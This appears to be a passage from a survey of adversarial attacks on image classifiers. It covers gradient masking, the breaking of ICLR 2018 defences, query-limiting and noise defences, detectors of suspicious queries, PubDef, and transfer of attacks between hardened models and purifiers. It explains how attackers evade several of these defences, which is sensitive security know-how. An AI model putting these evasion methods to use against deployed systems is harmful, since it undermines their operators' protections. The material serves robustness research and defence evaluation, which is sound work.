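Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't cover every kind of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the checks might miss some cases.

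A defender can also use a surrogate to test for gradient masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) uses gradients from a model without masking to guide an attack on the defended model, and reports signs of masking in several later defences. It traces some of the masking to label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of the correct class.

### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these ideas to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven masked their gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. The table shows three of the six.

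| Defence | Why the gradient fails | How the attackers replied | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Brightness values become strings of 0s and 1s, which change in jumps | Replace the jumps with ramps when computing the gradient | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | The picture changes randomly each time | Average the gradient over many random versions | 32.8% | 0% |
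| PixelDefend | A long calculation cleans the picture first, and slopes vanish along the way | Ignore the cleaning step when computing the gradient | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000, for example. Small changes in brightness usually leave the string unchanged, so the encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere. The attackers ran the real encoding to get the model's answer and used ramps that approximate it only to calculate the gradient. These gradients were slightly wrong, but the attack still worked when it took enough steps.

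In the original tests of thermometer encoding, accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% under examples transferred from another model, which suggested that the white-box attack was missing adversarial examples. Adversarial training alone left about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so adding the encoding had weakened the network. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the random-resizing defence, dismissed an attack on a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, but that kind of attack reduced the accuracy to zero.

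The seventh defence, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a related method kept 15% against perturbations about half as large.

### Giving the attacker less information

The simplest defence against attackers who can only send queries is to return labels without scores. OpenAI illustrates the weakness of this defence with a thought experiment in which a model stops giving probabilities and names only the most likely class. The model still labels every picture as it did before, so its mistakes remain. The attacker has fewer clues but can train a smooth model and use it to find inputs that fool the original. Hiding scores does mean that direct query attacks need many more queries, but the surrogates that fooled MetaMind's and Amazon's models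 had learned from labels alone.

The service can also limit how many queries each customer sends, but Papernot and colleagues argue that an attacker can spread the queries over several cooperating accounts. They also found that models with more input features or more complex tasks took more queries to imitate, so the defender can force the attacker to send more of them.

Adding random noise makes a model's answers less informative. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing noise defence against the Square Attack, which relies on small differences between scores. After 1,000 queries per picture, an otherwise undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.2% accurate without noise and 66.2% accurate with the stronger of two noise settings. The noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.3% to 89.2%.

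An attacker who knows about the noise can send the same picture several times and average the scores. This can take many queries, because halving the noise requires four times as many. An attacker who already has a surrogate can compute the adversarial example on it, where the target's noise has no effect.

A service can instead look for suspicious sequences of queries. Query attacks send many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary customers rarely do. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a detector that stores past queries and flags an account when a new query is too similar to several old ones. Blacklight, by Huiying Li and others, compares short fingerprints of the pictures, which makes it practical to check queries from all accounts together.

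These detectors stop standard query attacks, but attackers can adapt. In 2023 Ryan Feng and others designed attacks that use each rejection as information. The attacker first learns how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then takes steps of that size, trying a different step whenever the service rejects one. On several datasets, these attacks raised the success rate against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%. Detection also does little against transferred examples, because the attacker may need only one query.

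### Training on attacks from other models

Tramèr and colleagues tried to prevent masking with ensemble adversarial training, which makes some of the training examples on other networks, whose slopes don't change while the new network trains. Compared with ordinary one-step adversarial training, it lowered the error rate under the strongest transferred attack from 40.8% to 34.0% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception-ResNet v2. Errors on unaltered pictures rose by 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points.

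The Inception-ResNet came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, where attackers could not query the models. White-box attackers could still fool it by using repeated steps or a random first step. A later black-box attack, which combined momentum, random transformations and four surrogates, had a success rate of about 90% against this network and two Inception v3 networks hardened with the same kind of training.

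PubDef defends only against attacks transferred from public models. It assumes that the defender keeps the weights secret and blocks long series of queries, and that the attacker can't train a surrogate. The attacker can then choose only which public model and which attack method to use.

Sitawarin and colleagues first treated this as a game in which the defender picks one of four models, each trained against attacks from a different public model. When both sides randomized their choices optimally, the defender's average accuracy was 73%. A single model trained against attacks from all four public models was more than 90% accurate against each.

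For CIFAR-10, PubDef therefore uses one source model from each of four groups: ordinary models, two kinds of adversarially trained model, and models trained to cope with blur and other natural damage. The training examples come from PGD attacks on these source models. The researchers then tested the network against 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and reported its accuracy under the strongest combination.

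| Model | CIFAR-10: unaltered / attacked | ImageNet: unaltered / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model of the same design | 85.3% / 68.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef had seen only three or four of the 264 combinations in training. On ImageNet, the other combinations lowered its accuracy by at most a further 7.6 points. That test was not completely independent, because the researchers measured transfer from every public model when choosing the sources and replaced one source for ImageNet as a result. They made no replacement for CIFAR-10, where the further loss was only 1.7 points.

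PGD run directly on PubDef's network reduces its accuracy to 0%. Its gradients are therefore very useful to an attacker who has them, and the defense doesn't depend on masking them. Training made the network resist the directions that attacks from public models tend to take, but not the many others. Without added noise, 1,000 queries of the Square Attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network.

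The defence therefore relies on real secrecy. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can recover the weights from a model installed on users' devices, and that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate, perhaps on the target's own labels. They did not test the surrogate attack, which Papernot and colleagues had used.

### How much do the best models resist?

Researchers now compare adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with the full version of AutoAttack. One of AutoAttack's four attacks, the Square Attack, can expose some gradient masking that the other three would miss.

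*VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has improved, but slowly. In 2017 the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 46% under PGD. *Auto-ART* (2026), in a selection from March 2026, lists models from 2020 to 2023 with accuracies of 63% to 66% at a budget of 8/255. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and others reached about 74%, which still leaves about one picture in four misclassified after changes that people barely notice.

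Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured direct and transferred attacks on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 on images that all the models had classified correctly. Bold figures in the table are for direct attacks.

| Attack made on | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
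|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **32.2%** | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | **14.2%** | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | **42.0%** | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | **32.4%** |

Direct attacks did better than transferred ones against every classifier, as expected when gradients are useful. Adversarial examples made with seven attack methods on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the hardened ResNet-50 only 0.4% to 2.2% of the time, even though the two models have the same architecture.

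These low rates depend on the attacker having few choices. In the PubDef tests, the strongest of 264 attacks cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet model from 63.0% to 36.2%. Similarly, Mamede and colleagues found that most single surrogates worked badly with deepfake detectors, but at least one of many often succeeded.

### Shared weak spots

Wang and colleagues argue that defences of the same kind tend to leave the same pixels sensitive. To compare two classifiers, they reduce each one's input gradient to a map that gives a colour value +1 if its slope is clearly positive, −1 if clearly negative, and 0 if close to zero. The cosine similarity between two maps is high when the classifiers are sensitive to the same colour values in the same direction.

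The cosines were near zero for pairs that included an ordinary classifier, but positive for every pair of hardened ones. The hardened classifiers' sensitive pixels lay mostly on the object in the picture, while the ordinary classifiers' were scattered.

Among the adversarially trained classifiers, a transferred attack succeeded 10% to 32% as often as a direct attack on the same target. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the three other ordinary classifiers only 1.4% to 3.6% of the time, although direct attacks on such models almost always succeed. Adversarial training thus makes each model much harder to fool, but the attacks that still work are more likely to transfer between adversarially trained models than attacks on ordinary models are to transfer between ordinary ones.

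The effect was much larger for purifiers, programs that try to clean a picture before the classifier sees it. Wang and colleagues tested eight, including blurring, JPEG compression and several that use diffusion models to add noise to a picture and then remove it. They ran PGD through a fast diffusion purifier with three cleaning steps, averaged the gradients over its random choices, and tested the resulting pictures on the other purifiers.

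| Purifier in front of the target | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the surrogate purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring (mean filter) | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Across all eight purifiers, the average rose from about 16% to 79%. Every system in the test used the same ResNet-50 classifier and the attacker had a copy, so the result doesn't show that a stranger could break a private system as easily. The classifier also misread 2% to 13% of the pictures before any attack, depending on the purifier. But hiding which purifier a system uses, or switching between them at random, would give little protection against an attacker who knows the classifier.

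The choice of surrogate still mattered. Attacks made through the mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, probably because they relied on details that the stronger purifier removes.

Wang and colleagues found the same kind of sharing in systems that answer questions about pictures. They kept the language model fixed and changed only the image encoder. Attacks on a system with an ordinary CLIP encoder almost never worked on systems with hardened encoders. Attacks transferred between two of the hardened encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, succeeded 11.6% and 11.8% of the time, close to the 12.8% and 13.8% for direct attacks. Both encoders began as the same CLIP model, so their common origin may explain this transfer as much as their adversarial training does.
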